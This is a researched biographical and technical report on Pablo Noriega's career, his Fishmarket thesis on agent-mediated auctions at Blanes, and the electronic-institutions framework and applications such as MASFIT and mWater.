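# Pablo Noriega: from agent-mediated auctions to electronic institutions

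## Noriega's career in Mexico and Barcelona

Pablo Noriega is a computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), a centre of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) in Bellaterra, outside Barcelona. He studies how to set and enforce rules for software agents that deal with other software and with people on behalf of owners who may have no reason to trust one another. He began with auctions, and his 1997 doctoral thesis turned the fish auction of Blanes, a port on the Catalan coast, into the design for an electronic auction house. He then generalised that design into the electronic institution, a computational environment that lets diverse agents interact only in ways its rules allow. Since about 2016 he has written mainly about online systems and the values they should serve.

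An auction house is largely a set of restrictions on who may enter, what they may do there and what they owe afterwards, and somebody chose each restriction for a reason. In *Agent Mediated Auctions*, the published version of his thesis, Noriega (1999) credited the fish market with keeping the bargaining fair and the transactions accountable, and proposed similar arrangements for software. This early work already dealt with values, and he later asked more openly which values a system's rules should promote, and for whom.

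### Agents, open systems and norms

An agent is a program or a person that acts on its own towards goals within a shared environment. Noriega's thesis uses a description from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, in which an agent is situated in an environment, reacts to what happens there, interacts with other agents, and is autonomous, meaning that nobody controls its every move. For example, a program that buys fish for a restaurant would be an agent because it monitors the price and the other bidders and decides for itself when to buy.

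A multi-agent system consists of several interacting agents, often built or owned by different parties. Their interaction makes such systems hard to design for. In a fish auction like the one in Blanes, a buying program's best bid depends on what its rivals will do, but the program has no information about what the fish is worth to them. It also has very little time to calculate a bid, because the price moves fast.

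In an open system, agents built by outsiders may enter and leave. The designer can't inspect or rewrite their code, and has to expect that some agents will be incompetent and others dishonest. But the designer does control the place where the agents meet.

This explains the interest in norms, which are rules about what agents may, must or must not do. A market might require buyers to show that they can pay before they bid, forbid bids outside the bidding round, and require the winner to pay. People sometimes break such rules, and much of the research on norms in multi-agent systems concerns whether to make violations impossible, punish them, or build agents that reason about when to comply.

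### Work in Mexico

Noriega's first degree is hard to establish. In the acknowledgments to his thesis, he thanks Javier Fernández Pacheco, who taught him mathematics as an undergraduate, but he does not name the degree or the university. His *Personal Webpage* lists interests, projects and events but has no CV, and it seems to have been unchanged since early 2009. IIIA's staff list does not include degrees.

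Noriega wrote his earliest known publication with the same teacher. DBLP's *3rd SIGDOC 1984*, a page of the standard computer-science bibliography, lists their seven-page paper from a conference on systems documentation in Mexico City. The paper is about how to document programs written in APL, a programming language that replaces most words with compact mathematical symbols. Thirteen years later, Noriega wrote that the traces of APL in his thesis were a homage to Fernández Pacheco.

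The next item after that paper in DBLP's *Pablo Noriega* dates from 1996. The gap is consistent with his being busy with practical jobs, several of which he describes in the acknowledgments, though without dates. It doesn't prove that he wrote nothing, since DBLP's coverage of Mexican work from the 1980s is probably thin.

One was at INEGI, Mexico's national statistics institute. INEGI's *Programa Anual de Investigación 2025* (2024) gives its current name as the National Institute of Statistics and Geography; the final "I" of the acronym stands for informatics, which used to be part of the name. That older remit helps to explain why a computer scientist would work there and become interested in policy. Noriega traced his concern with the practical and social implications of agents to his experience at INEGI and to the members of an advisory group on informatics policy, the Grupo Consultivo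 de Política Informática. He didn't say what post he held. In 2009 his web page still listed "IT Policy" as one of his four research interests, along with electronic institutions, regulated agent systems and automated negotiation.

He also helped design Compranet, the Mexican government's online system for public procurement. Procurement resembles an auction in that a public body announces what it wants to buy and suppliers make offers under fixed rules, which exist largely to prevent favouritism and fraud. His two thesis advisers, Ramon López de Mántaras and Carles Sierra, wrote in their foreword to the book that Compranet had strongly influenced his choice of auctions as a subject. Probably the most important fact about his years in Mexico is that he helped design a real system of rules for competing traders before he wrote any theory about one. Neither he nor his advisers specified which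 part of Compranet was his.

Noriega also worked with Santiago Negrete and Edgar González on what he calls "Dialogical Systems", though he doesn't explain whether it was a company, a project or just a name the three of them used. He credits it with his preoccupation with dialogue and some "probably healthy" contamination by philosophy. In their foreword, the advisers describe his earlier work on computational dialectics, the study of argument and debate in forms that a computer can process, as one of the foundations of the thesis. The thesis treats agents as parties to a conversation with explicit shared conventions, an unusual way to look at an auction that his earlier work on dialogue may explain.

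While he was a doctoral student in Barcelona, Noriega was also president of the board of LANIA (Laboratorio Nacional de Informática Avanzada), a computing research and teaching centre in Xalapa, Veracruz. The role was probably minor, since he joked that the board let him "pose" as president without any serious work to do. He also thanked its members for keeping alive his hope of a position at LANIA, so he was evidently still thinking of a job in Mexico when he finished his thesis.

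### The doctorate at IIIA

Noriega came to the doctorate late, more than ten years after a researcher named Jaume Agustí first made him think seriously about a doctoral programme. López de Mántaras encouraged the plan, and he and Francesc Esteva invited Noriega to IIIA. A grant from CONACYT, Mexico's national science council, supported his three-year stay. Noriega called himself an unorthodox student and compared his advisers' job to taming a tiger that had already tasted human flesh. He submitted the thesis to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in December 1997, with López de Mántaras and Sierra as co-advisers. IIIA published it in 1999 as the eighth volume of its monograph series, with a foreword by the advisers dated July 1998. Both 1997 and 1999 therefore appear as the thesis's date.

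The institute was young at the time. According to IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2023*, it grew out of a small group that began research in 1985 at the Centre for Advanced Studies in Blanes. López de Mántaras and Sierra attributed the choice of the Blanes fish auction to the institute's former location there. In 1994 the group became an institute and moved to the Universitat Autònoma's campus in Bellaterra. IIIA now works on machine learning, logic and reasoning, and multi-agent systems. In 2023 it had 79 full-time staff, including 29 students, and had produced 113 doctoral theses since its founding.

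In their 1998 foreword to Noriega's thesis, his advisers wrote that it had opened a new line of research at IIIA. They reported that the institute now had a sizeable group working on electronic commerce with agents, including several doctoral students, and that companies had asked to cooperate. His advisers were not neutral, but the bibliography supports their main point. DBLP lists ten items under Noriega's name from 1996 to 1999, all written with colleagues and nearly all on auctions, trading or negotiation. The thesis also had institutional backing. Noriega mentions that a Spanish research project, SMASH, committed IIIA to multi-agent systems, which allowed him to make his own research part of the group's.

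### Return to IIIA and present position

Noriega's career immediately afterwards is less clear. In the acknowledgments he writes of his three years in Barcelona as already over, yet the 1999 monograph gives IIIA as his institution. DBLP lists nothing by him for 2000 or 2001, and his papers resume in 2002, with Sierra. By 2009 his web page gave an IIIA address and a full list of projects, including a white paper on mediation in Catalonia and a European project on scientific publishing. The year he joined IIIA's staff is not established, since neither that page nor the institute's staff list gives a date.

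IIIA-CSIC's *Staff & Students* currently lists Noriega among its adjunct scientists as "Científico Ad Honorem", and the institute's *Multiagent Systems* page gives him the same title. CSIC's *Manual de gestión del personal que presta servicios en los institutos* defines this status. It is open to career researchers with outstanding records who retire, normally at 70 or later, and who are taking part in a current research project or contract. They receive no pay, since they draw a pension, though a project may cover their travel. The status lasts only as long as the project, up to a maximum of six years unless CSIC's president extends it. Ad honorem researchers may use the institute's facilities and join its research teams, but they cannot head a department. When a member of the public argued that this amounted to employment under another name, CSIC replied that such researchers have no employment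 relationship with it, according to Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2025).

If IIIA follows CSIC's rules, Noriega's title also means that he held a permanent civil-service research post before he retired. The rules reserve "Científico" for people who retired from the grade of Científico Titular, or tenured scientist; those who retired from higher grades become "Investigador" or "Profesor". In its 2023 report, IIIA marked López de Mántaras and Esteva as ad honorem but not Noriega, and it named him as principal investigator of DESAFIA2030, a 2023–2024 CSIC project on training for and monitoring the ethical challenges of using AI. This suggests that he retired after 2023, although a missing label in a staff list is weak evidence.

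Noriega has continued to publish since he retired. Two of his book chapters came out in 2026, and a third, on sustainable tourism, is in press. He wrote one of the 2026 chapters with Enric Plaza, an IIIA colleague he had thanked in his thesis. It is about value alignment, the degree to which a system's behaviour, or the norms governing it, promotes the values people hold. The other, written with the legal scholar Pompeu Casanovas, is about the governance of artificial agents.

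### Editing and collaborators

Noriega has also done a good deal of organising for his small research field. As of August 2024, DBLP listed him as an editor of eight volumes. The first, edited with Sierra in 1999, collected papers from a workshop on electronic trading by agents. Four more come from COIN, a workshop series on coordination, organisations, institutions and norms. He co-edited the proceedings of the 2006, 2007, 2011 and 2015 meetings, which appeared between 2007 and 2016. COIN brought together people working on the same problem, some by designing the organisation and others by designing agents able to reason about its rules. Noriega has published on both approaches but has worked mostly on the first.

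The 2013 volume *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* is the closest Noriega has come to editing a reference work. He edited it with Giulia Andrighetto, Guido Governatori and Leendert van der Torre after a 2012 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts small invited meetings in computer science. He was also first author of its chapter on the social perspective on regulated multi-agent systems and one of more than twenty authors on another chapter, about the uses of norms. He had helped edit the record of a 2009 Dagstuhl seminar on the same subject.

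Noriega rarely publishes alone, and in his thesis he wondered whether any work can be claimed as one individual's. Five people who appear often in the rest of this report are introduced here, with the years of their joint publications with him according to DBLP.

Carles Sierra, Noriega's former adviser, is a research professor at IIIA and signed its 2023 report as director. He and Noriega published together from 1996 to 2021. Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar, who wrote much of the software for the electronic fish market and is now also a research professor at IIIA, published with Noriega from 1997 to 2013. Julian Padget, a British computer scientist, supervised part of that programming and pressed Noriega on exactly how the bidding worked. He and Noriega published together from 1997 to 2023, with a long break after their first publication.

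The other two came later. Mark d'Inverno, of Goldsmiths in London and an adjunct scientist at IIIA, first co-authored a paper with Noriega in 2011, on socially aware agents, and their collaboration continued to 2023. Harko Verhagen, of Stockholm University, started as a fellow editor of the 2009 Dagstuhl record and was also still writing with Noriega in 2023. From 2014 onwards, Padget, d'Inverno and Verhagen worked regularly with him as a group, which produced most of his work on designing online systems around values.

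## The Fishmarket thesis on agent-mediated auctions

Noriega's work with Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Padget began as a search for a problem on which to test software agents. The idea of a fish auction came from a conversation with Sierra and Pere Garcia, another IIIA researcher, and Noriega describes the early Fishmarket project as a toy problem with a hint of practical use. Blanes was convenient because people at the institute already knew members of the fishermen's guild there. It also proved useful because the guild, among the first in Spain to automate its auction, still held a traditional spoken one in the mornings, so he could compare the same market with and without automation.

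An auction suited the purpose because bidding is easy but bidding well is hard. A buyer at Blanes only has to press a button, but when to press it depends on the quality of the fish, its likely resale price, the buyer's own needs and the rival buyers. Almost anyone can connect a program to the auction, since there is only one move to learn, and differences in the results should then come mostly from how the programs make decisions.

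### The market at Blanes

The Blanes fleet has close to 70 boats, and the guild sells the catch twice a day in a downward-bidding (Dutch) auction, in which the price falls until a buyer stops it. In the electronic version, staff first weigh, grade and tag each box. The computer sets an opening price, usually 20% above the last price for that type of fish, and the auctioneer starts the clock. The price drops on two display boards until a buyer presses a button on an infrared remote control. Buyers can walk around inspecting the boxes, or hide their interest by bidding from the bar.

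Each buyer has a credit line with the guild, and the guild makes sure that the fisherman gets paid for every box it sells, so buyers and sellers don't need to trust each other or even speak. Noriega sorts the conditions that make this possible into four groups: how goods come to market, who may take part, how people must behave there, and how they must honour their commitments. He calls the whole arrangement an institution, a word he took from the economist Douglass North, who defined it as a set of artificial constraints that shape human interaction. Noriega says he was "re-inventing the wheel" when a friend, Néstor Duch Gary, pointed him to North's work.

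The guild enforces some of its rules by making forbidden actions impossible, rather than punishing them afterwards. For example, a buyer whose credit has run out can't bid electronically, because the remote control stops working. Later work calls this kind of enforcement regimentation.

Other rules depend on people. The buyer with the dead remote control can ask for more credit on the spot, and the auctioneer may agree if the buyer has a good record, since another serious bidder helps raise the price. Fishermen have to put fish of different quality into separate lots, and some have a reason to hide poor fish among the good. Staff can catch this when they tag the boxes, when the auctioneer looks over the lot, or when a buyer brings it back, but the checks aren't foolproof. The guild relies on tax inspectors to stop fishermen from selling privately to avoid its 2% commission and the tax, because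 it has no mechanism of its own to do so.

Noriega thought the auctioneer's judgement about pace and credit was often good for business, and he didn't conclude that a market should automate everything. For him, the real test was whether buyers and sellers trusted the market. The software version, however, removed most of the staff's discretion.

### The auction as a conversation

Noriega argues that when an auction moves onto a network, every interaction becomes a message, and only what people or programs do through the computer can commit them. He therefore proposes a "dialogical stance", which treats a multi-agent system as a conversation under shared conventions.

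The messages are illocutions, a term from the philosophy of language for utterances that do something, such as offering, accepting or commanding. Each has a type, a speaker, one or more receivers, a content and a time. In slightly simplified notation,

offer(auctioneer, all: sell(box 12, 1,800); t)

is an offer from the auctioneer to everyone present, at time t, to sell box 12 for 1,800. A buyer who replies with a bid accepts the offer and takes on the obligation to pay. Silence after an offer is the only act in the auction without a message of its own, and it means that nobody wants the fish at that price.

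Noriega deliberately requires little of the participants. They must have something like beliefs, which the conversation can change, and obey a common protocol that determines which messages may follow which. They can be people or programs, and they don't have to be rational or understand one another. These minimal requirements are probably the approach's most useful feature for an open system, because the designer of an auction house can't count on much more from a stranger's agent.

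In this model, an institution has three parts. The *dialogical framework* consists of the roles, the message types, and the vocabulary for goods, prices, accounts and places that all participants must share before they can communicate. The Fishmarket has eight roles. Buyers and sellers come from outside, and the other six roles are for staff, including the auctioneer and a buyer manager who handles credit. Buyers and sellers communicate only with staff.

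The *performative structure* is the network of scenes and the paths agents may take between them. A scene is a structured conversation in a particular place, with roles that different agents can fill. The Fishmarket has ten scenes. A buyer registers in one, opens a credit line in another and then enters the auction hall. Before leaving the market, it must go through the delivery room to settle its account.

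The *rules of behaviour* set out what an agent in a given role must do in a given situation, usually in if–then form. For example, if the auctioneer asks about a buyer's credit and the buyer has enough, the buyer manager deducts the price and replies that the bid is valid.

To make a stranger's program follow the rules, Noriega introduces the governor, software that belongs to the institution and stands between it and the agent. He got the idea from the remote controls at Blanes. In its simplest form, the governor filters messages in both directions, blocking those that would harm the institution and passing on the information the agent needs. A more ambitious version would supervise the agent and act for or against it. Neither version requires the auction house to see the agent's code.

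### One bidding round

The thesis states its bidding rules in symbols, without fixed amounts. This example uses the settings that Béjar and Rodríguez-Aguilar report in *To Bid or not To Bid* for a student tournament. The price falls in steps of 50 euros, and the fine for a bad bid and the price increase after a failed sale are both 25%. The buyers and their credit are invented.

The auctioneer offers a box of fish at 2,000 euros and starts lowering the price. At 1,600, buyers A and B bid at the same moment. The auctioneer declares a collision without checking whether either can pay, and offers the box again at 25% above the tied bids, back at 2,000 euros. This gives A and B a chance to show which of them would pay more. Two programs with the same strategy might keep colliding, so after a set number of collisions in a row the auctioneer picks one bidder at random and has its credit checked.

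The price falls again, and at 1,800 buyer C bids alone. The auctioneer asks the buyer manager about C's credit, which is only 1,000, so the bid is invalid. C must pay a fine of 25% of the price, or 450, which leaves it with 550. The box goes up for sale again at 2,250. If C bids immediately, it will owe a second fine, of 562.50, which it can't pay, so the house will take the remaining 550 and expel C from the market.

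If C does not bid, buyer A, who has 5,000 in credit, is the only bidder at 1,700. The buyer manager deducts the price, leaving A with 3,300, and the auctioneer declares the box sold. If nobody bids, the price keeps falling until it reaches the seller's minimum, called the reserve price, and the auctioneer withdraws the box.

Blanes has neither these fines nor a reserve price. The fines presumably exist because a program could send one worthless bid after another, and each would interrupt the sale for everybody else.

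### From rules to software

Turning these rules into software took several attempts, beginning in 1996. In one early prototype, FM96.1, the auctioneer had to check that every silent buyer was still connected before it could announce the next price, so a slow buyer could hold everyone up. Noriega also realised that, without a clever way of waiting for the first bid, an auction could look like downward bidding but be equivalent to a sealed-bid auction.

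FM96.5, a more complete version in Java, solved the problem without requiring everyone's clocks to agree. Each buyer uses a software remote control, which receives the falling prices and sends back the price at which the buyer bids. When the auctioneer receives the first bid, it notifies all the remote controls and waits for them to acknowledge. The network delivers each remote control's messages in order, so a bid sent before an acknowledgement also arrives before it. Once all the remote controls have acknowledged, the auctioneer has every bid, and the highest wins even if a slow connection delayed it.

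These remote controls were the first working version of the governor. They belonged to the auction house but ran on the buyer's or seller's computer, and buyers and sellers could communicate with the house only through them.

Rodríguez-Aguilar, Martín and colleagues (1998) then extended FM96.5 into a test-bed for trading agents, FM97.6, and used it to run a very simple tournament between rudimentary buyers. FM97.7, the version in the thesis, let users adjust the auction house's rules, set up tournaments and score the results. People and programs could compete in the same auction. In October 1998, IIIA-CSIC announced a first public release, FM0.9beta, available to download and meant to help developers tune their agents before using them in real markets.

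Noriega says he wrote none of the code. He gives most of the credit for the programming to Rodríguez-Aguilar, who developed FM96.5 and the three versions before it, and to Francisco Martín, who wrote the first demonstration and probably also had the idea of turning the auction into a tournament. Maurizio Giordano was the main programmer of FM96.1. Noriega's first degree was in actuarial science, according to the advisers' certificate in the copy of the thesis he deposited with the university.

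Padget, who supervised part of the programming, also influenced the theory. Accountability is one of the thesis's main theoretical concerns, and Noriega says the first questions about it came from a discussion with Padget and Rodríguez-Aguilar about how to program a bidding round. Sierra was involved in formalising the market from the start, and the chapters on formal agents, implementation and negotiation all draw on joint papers. Noriega's own contribution is harder to isolate, but it seems to be mainly the close study of Blanes and the general theory of institutions he built on it.

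### The student tournament

In spring 2000, undergraduates on an artificial intelligence course at the Technical University of Catalonia entered 16 buyer agents in a Fishmarket tournament. The university had been holding such tournaments for five years. The students worked in teams of three, and part of their mark depended on how well their agent did. According to Béjar and Rodríguez-Aguilar, the agents started in four groups of four. The best two from each went on to a second round, and four agents reached the final.

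Each contest consisted of ten auctions. Every buyer started each auction with 17,500 euros of credit, and the computer generated between 1 and 15 boxes of each of five kinds of seafood, with random prices. Buyers knew each box's expected resale price but not its reserve price. An agent's score was the sum of its profits, with the profit from auction number k multiplied by ln(k + 1). A euro earned in the tenth auction was therefore worth about three and a half times as much as one earned in the first. The organisers chose this formula to reward agents that learned during the contest.

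Most of the students noticed that the right strategy depended on the length of the auction. With about 20 boxes for sale, the buyers had more money than they could spend, so it made sense to buy quickly, near the opening price. With up to 75 boxes, the buyers ran out of money before all the fish was sold. An agent could wait for its rivals to spend their credit and then buy at close to the reserve price, if it could guess what that was. Most agents also compared the total resale value of the fish with the total money in the market to estimate the profit from a purchase.

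The winner, HumbleJES, had the simplest strategy in the final. It kept updating that comparison for the remaining boxes and adjusted it by a fixed profit target. If its planned bid was more than any rival could afford, it lowered the bid to just above the most any of them could pay. If no rival could afford the box at all, it waited for the estimated reserve price.

The runner-up, garsa, made its comparison once per auction and then adjusted to what the others were bidding. The Pretender, which came third, used a form of reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour according to how well its earlier choices turned out. TokOchons, which came last, stored past auctions and consulted those of a similar length. HumbleJES led from the start, while the other three were roughly level until garsa pulled away in the seventh auction.

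Béjar and Rodríguez-Aguilar concluded that sophisticated strategies had no evident advantage over simple ones, though they thought good learning might help in a more changeable market. A single final between four student programs is too little evidence for a much stronger conclusion. Practice may have mattered more than design, since most of the agents eliminated in the first round came from groups that hadn't taken part in private trial tournaments.

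The market's rules on information probably helped HumbleJES as well. All the buyers started with the same credit, and the auctioneer announced who had bought each box and for how much, so buyers could easily work out how much credit a rival had left. At Blanes, only the buyer and the guild know the buyer's credit, so the winner's best trick would have been much harder to use there.

### What the rules guarantee

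The thesis's central claim is that suitable restrictions allow very different agents to interact successfully, even when nobody knows how they work internally. The claim holds up well for some kinds of misbehaviour. In FM96.5, an outsider's agent can't bid after a round has closed, take fish it can't pay for or leave without settling its account. The tournament is modest evidence that the approach works in practice, since 16 programs by different teams could compete under the same rules. But it tested bidding strategies, and Béjar and Rodríguez-Aguilar report no attempt to break into the auction house or cheat it.

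The guarantees also hold only if the network does not lose, duplicate or reorder messages, and nobody tampers with the remote control, which runs on the outsider's own computer. Noriega and his colleagues left out cryptography and low-level security on the grounds that others were already working on them. That was reasonable for a prototype, but it means FM96.5 was not ready for a determined attacker.

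The rules also don't protect an agent from its own bad judgement. A program that stops the clock too early on every box will overpay every time, and the auction house will accept its bids as long as its credit lasts. At Blanes, the house works mainly in the sellers' interest, and the auctioneer tries to get as much for the fish as possible. The fairness that FM96.5 was built to ensure is between competing buyers, who should all have the same opportunity to bid.

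Collusion is a more serious gap. If four buyers agree in advance that only one of them will bid on each box, the price will fall further than it should and the sellers will lose money. But every message will be legal, so a governor that checks messages one at a time won't block any of them. Noriega knew this and left coalitions between buyers out of the protocol because he thought of them as happening outside the market. Yet regulations for Blanes from the early 1400s already restricted partnerships between fish buyers, and the real market's present boss can suspend a session when buyers are obviously colluding. The Fishmarket's boss can also force the market to close, but no rule connects that power to collusion.

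The rule for collisions has a smaller loophole. Since the auctioneer doesn't check the credit of buyers who tie, two buyers with no money could bid together and send the price back up at no cost. Noriega noticed the problem but thought abuse unlikely, because if the two failed to bid at exactly the same moment, one of them would face a fine. The random draw after repeated collisions would also eventually expose one of them.

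Noriega wanted the auction house to be accountable too. He argued that an agent's owner should in principle be able to sue the house and win if an independent audit could show that the agent had followed the rules and the house had failed to enforce them. That would require exact rules and reliable records, which the Fishmarket software partly provided. But he called his own formal treatment of trust "timid", and a student tournament with simulated money did not test whether a court would accept the records.

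## Electronic institutions as a general framework

Douglass North counted all the rules of the game in a society as institutions, whether formal or informal, which gave Noriega a reason to think that the fish auction was one case of something much larger. *Communicating Open Systems* (2012), which Noriega wrote with d'Inverno, Luck and others, gives the example of Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual for running meetings. Its rules apply whoever attends and whatever the motion is about. If software could hold strangers' programs to the rules of an auction, it could perhaps also hold them to the rules of a hotel, a supply chain or a water market.

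### From one auction house to a set of tools

The first obstacle was the amount of work, because the programmers had built special infrastructure for each Fishmarket prototype and a different kind of institution would have meant starting almost from scratch. Rodríguez-Aguilar's doctoral thesis, *On the design and construction of agent-mediated institutions* (2001), supervised by Pere Garcia and Sierra, addressed how to design and build such institutions in general, with auction houses as one example. The group's later papers cite his thesis, Noriega's and Marc Esteva's (2003) for the details of the model.

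Esteva, de la Cruz and Sierra then produced ISLANDER (2002), a graphical editor. The designer draws the scenes and the paths between them, defines the roles and messages, and saves the result as a file that other software can read. Before anyone runs the design, ISLANDER checks it for terms used inconsistently, parts of the structure that don't fit together, and places where agents could get stuck.

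AMELI (2004), by Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and two colleagues, runs an institution from the file that defines its rules. The same program can run an auction house or a hotel, and a designer can change a rule by loading a new file. AMELI gives every outside agent a governor, and other staff programs manage each scene, each passage between scenes and the institution as a whole. An outside agent can be built in any way, as long as it can open a communication channel to its governor.

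The group combined these tools with a simulator and some support for building agents in the Electronic Institutions Development Environment (EIDE), which it described in 2005 and demonstrated in 2008. Designers could use EIDE from the first drawing through testing to a running system. It was harder for ordinary users, because anyone who wanted to take part through its general-purpose interface had to learn the formal language in which the agents exchanged messages. Noriega co-wrote the 2005 description, but not the papers that introduced ISLANDER and AMELI.

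### What an electronic institution is

In its mature form, an electronic institution is a restricted virtual environment for some collective activity, in which an action takes effect only if it satisfies the stated conventions. The institution keeps a shared record of who is present, what roles they have, what they have said and details such as their remaining credit. Agents can change that record only by sending messages. The software checks each message against the sender's role, the scene and the history, and updates the record only if the message is admissible.

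The model's world is made only of messages, but these can be enough to carry out a real activity. In correspondence chess, as d'Inverno and colleagues point out, the players post their moves and the game is still chess. Similarly, the announcement of a sale in an auction can trigger a bank transfer, although the engineers of each application have to connect the messages to the bank because the model doesn't cover that step.

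An electronic institution differs from an organisation. The fishermen's guild at Blanes is an organisation, with staff, costs and an interest in selling fish at a good price. The institution is the set of conventions the guild follows when selling the fish, and another guild could adopt the same ones. The model describes roles and conventions but leaves out employment policy, incentives and whether the organisation meets its goals. The group did not always keep to this distinction. In a footnote, d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that they also use "institution" for the organisation, the specification and the running software.

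A communication protocol is narrower in scope than an institution. It determines which messages may follow one another in a single conversation, and every scene contains one. The institution connects the scenes and carries consequences from one to the next, so a buyer that wins a box in the auction still owes the money when it reaches the payment scene, even if its own program has no record of the sale.

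A market mechanism also differs from an electronic institution. Economists who design mechanisms look for rules under which self-interested participants will produce a result with known properties, such as a stable equilibrium. Sierra, in *Agent-Mediated Electronic Commerce* (2004), treats organisation, mechanism and trust as three separate ingredients of electronic commerce, and puts electronic institutions under organisation. An auction house could replace downward bidding with sealed bids in one scene and leave admission, credit and settlement unchanged. Perfect enforcement of the rules therefore doesn't make the outcome efficient or fair. But designers can use an institution to test a proposed mechanism with people or programs and look for unexpected results, which d'Inverno and colleagues list among its uses.

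### The formal specification

By 2012 researchers had published a great deal on electronic institutions, but they often assumed different meanings for the basic terms. *Communicating Open Systems* was an attempt to settle those meanings. It gives the whole model in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic for stating exactly what form a program's data may take and how each operation may change them. The authors dedicated the paper to Esteva, who had died in December 2011. Many of its ideas came from their work together.

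The specification contains 15 operations. Agents trigger six of them, by asking for access, joining, speaking, choosing the scenes they want to enter next, dropping those choices, and leaving. The institution's software triggers the other nine, which include opening and closing scenes and moving agents between them. Agents are therefore free to decide when to join or leave, what to say and where to go, but only the institution can turn those decisions into changes in the shared record.

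One condition in the specification concerns exits. For a role r, let access(r) be the points in a scene's conversation at which an agent in that role may enter, and leaving(r) the points at which it may leave. Let moves* contain every pair of points that a chain of permitted moves connects. The scene is well formed only if

for every r and every c₁ in access(r), there is some c₂ in leaving(r) with (c₁, c₂) in moves*.

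In other words, any agent that can enter must have some way to leave. In the group's downward-bidding scene, the auctioneer enters at "start auction" and can reach "end auction", where it may leave, so the design meets the condition. D'Inverno and colleagues then give a faulty version that has an exit for buyers but none for the auctioneer. This version fails the condition, and the designer can correct the mistake before any agent is trapped. The condition guarantees only that an exit exists, so an auctioneer that never ended the auction would still keep everyone waiting.

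A formal account therefore gives designers an exact standard to check against, and gives other programmers a blueprint for building a compatible system without AMELI. It also removes the ambiguity of ordinary description, which is easy to get wrong. For example, an informal summary of the fish market in the submitted version of the paper says that the sellers pay for the fish and the buyers collect the money.

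Some of the benefits had not yet been realised in 2012. D'Inverno and colleagues checked the exits by hand. ISLANDER tested some of the specification's conditions, but its programmers had to build in each test separately, and no automatic method could prove that a system made with the tools satisfied the whole model.

### A fish buyer's agent in MASFIT

In its most practical application, the group returned to the fish markets. In *MASFIT* (2004), Cuni, Esteva and colleagues describe a system that lets buyers send software agents to several real auctions at once, while other buyers bid in person. Noriega was not a co-author, but they cite his thesis as a source for the approach. They specified the institution in ISLANDER and ran it on AMELI.

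In their example, the owner of an agent called buyer2 wants four boxes of sardines at up to 12.50 euros, from either Tarragona or Vilanova. An agent can bid at an auction house only if its owner has registered there in person, so each house keeps control over its customers. Buyer2 first enters an admission scene for the whole federation of markets. It then moves to an information scene, where it can ask about past sales and learn which auction houses are connected.

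Next, buyer2 applies for admission at Tarragona. After admitting it, the institution creates a software remote control for it, and the two have to meet before either can go further. The remote control then enters the auction room, while buyer2 goes to the scenes that announce new lots and results. Buyer2 also gives the remote control bidding orders in a private scene. An agent can be in several scenes at once and can have a remote control in each market.

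When Tarragona registers a suitable lot of sardines, buyer2 sets its remote control to bid at 12.50 euros. Two rivals set limits of 12 and 10 euros. The price falls by four steps a second, and the first step at or below 12.50 is 12.40, so buyer2's remote control bids and gets three boxes at that price. Buyer2 still needs one box, which it can look for in either market.

The remote controls run on the auction house's computers, although the buyers' agents run elsewhere. Cuni and colleagues chose this for speed, since a bid that arrives late is worthless. It also means that outsiders no longer hold the remote controls, as they did in the Fishmarket.

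MASFIT reached the pilot stage, with EU funding, at the Tarragona and Vilanova auction houses. The developers compared two buying strategies in simulation, and some users checked whether the agents' bids were reasonable. In 2004, Cuni and colleagues wrote that the system was "currently entering commercial exploitation", and Sierra described it as a commercial product developed with AUTEC, a small company in the fish sector. The public record does not show whether regular trading followed, how many buyers used the system or for how long. Sierra conceded that companies were adopting agent technology a little more slowly than he and his colleagues had expected five years earlier.

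### Trading water rights

Noriega was more directly involved in mWater, an electronic market for water-use rights, which he developed with Vicente Botti, Antonio Garrido, Adriana Giret and others at the Universitat Politècnica de València. Water is scarce on Spain's Mediterranean coast, and Botti, Garrido and colleagues explain that the country was debating transfers between river basins and beginning to regulate water banks. In mWater, agents trade rights within one closed basin. The system can generate populations of software traders, let people join them, and measure how the market performs under different rules.

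mWater was a research prototype. Botti, Criado and colleagues (2010), in *mWater prototype #2 analysis and design*, were still drafting the second version in December 2010, and Garrido, Giret and Noriega, in *mWater*, called the project a "sandbox". It was valuable for electronic institutions mainly because water is much harder to regulate than fish. Botti Navarro, Garrido Tejero and colleagues (2013), in *mWater Analysis*, list national laws, the policies of basin managers and the social norms of local users, all of which apply to the same trade. They proposed building some of these into the software as hard limits and writing others as explicit statements that agents could reason about.

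### Rules that software can't enforce

That division responded to the main objection to electronic institutions. Regimentation, which makes a forbidden action impossible, suits only what a machine can detect and block. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (2006), Aldewereld, Dignum, Noriega and colleagues wrote that existing systems relied mostly on constraints that severely limited the agents' autonomy. Outside Noriega's group, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti observed in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) that agents in an ISLANDER institution cannot violate its norms, whereas most researchers accept that an agent in an open world may decide that breaking a rule is worth the penalty.

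The loss of autonomy matters little in an auction, because no bidder needs to be free to bid money it doesn't have. It matters more where a rule has exceptions the designer didn't foresee, because an agent cannot break the rule even when doing so would serve everyone better.

Detection is the more serious difficulty. A governor can refuse a bid because the bid is a message that passes through it. But if a farmer sells a water right and keeps pumping, the pumping happens outside the institution and produces no message. Noriega and his Valencia colleagues studied a case in mWater in 2010 and concluded that the enforcement methods then available in electronic institutions could not deal with it properly.

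Some years earlier, *Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega, 2006) had presented electronic institutions as one type of device for regulating agents and concentrated on the practical problems of designing and building real ones. The title suggests part of an answer, which is that an institution, like a fence, is useful if its designer chooses sensibly what to put inside it, but it cannot control what lies outside.

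The Valencia work also supplied a grievance scene, in which a neighbour who notices the farmer's pump can bring a complaint inside the institution. The software cannot control the pumping, but the complaint and the ruling are messages, so the institution can regulate who may make them and in what order. Something similar happens at Blanes when a buyer brings back a lot with poor fish hidden in it.

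This is a reasonable extension, but it works only when somebody notices the violation and has a reason to complain. If all the farmers in a basin take too much water and the harm falls on the river, there may be no complaint. The group offered the grievance scene as a first solution for mWater, and the scene would still need outside evidence of how much water each farmer had pumped.

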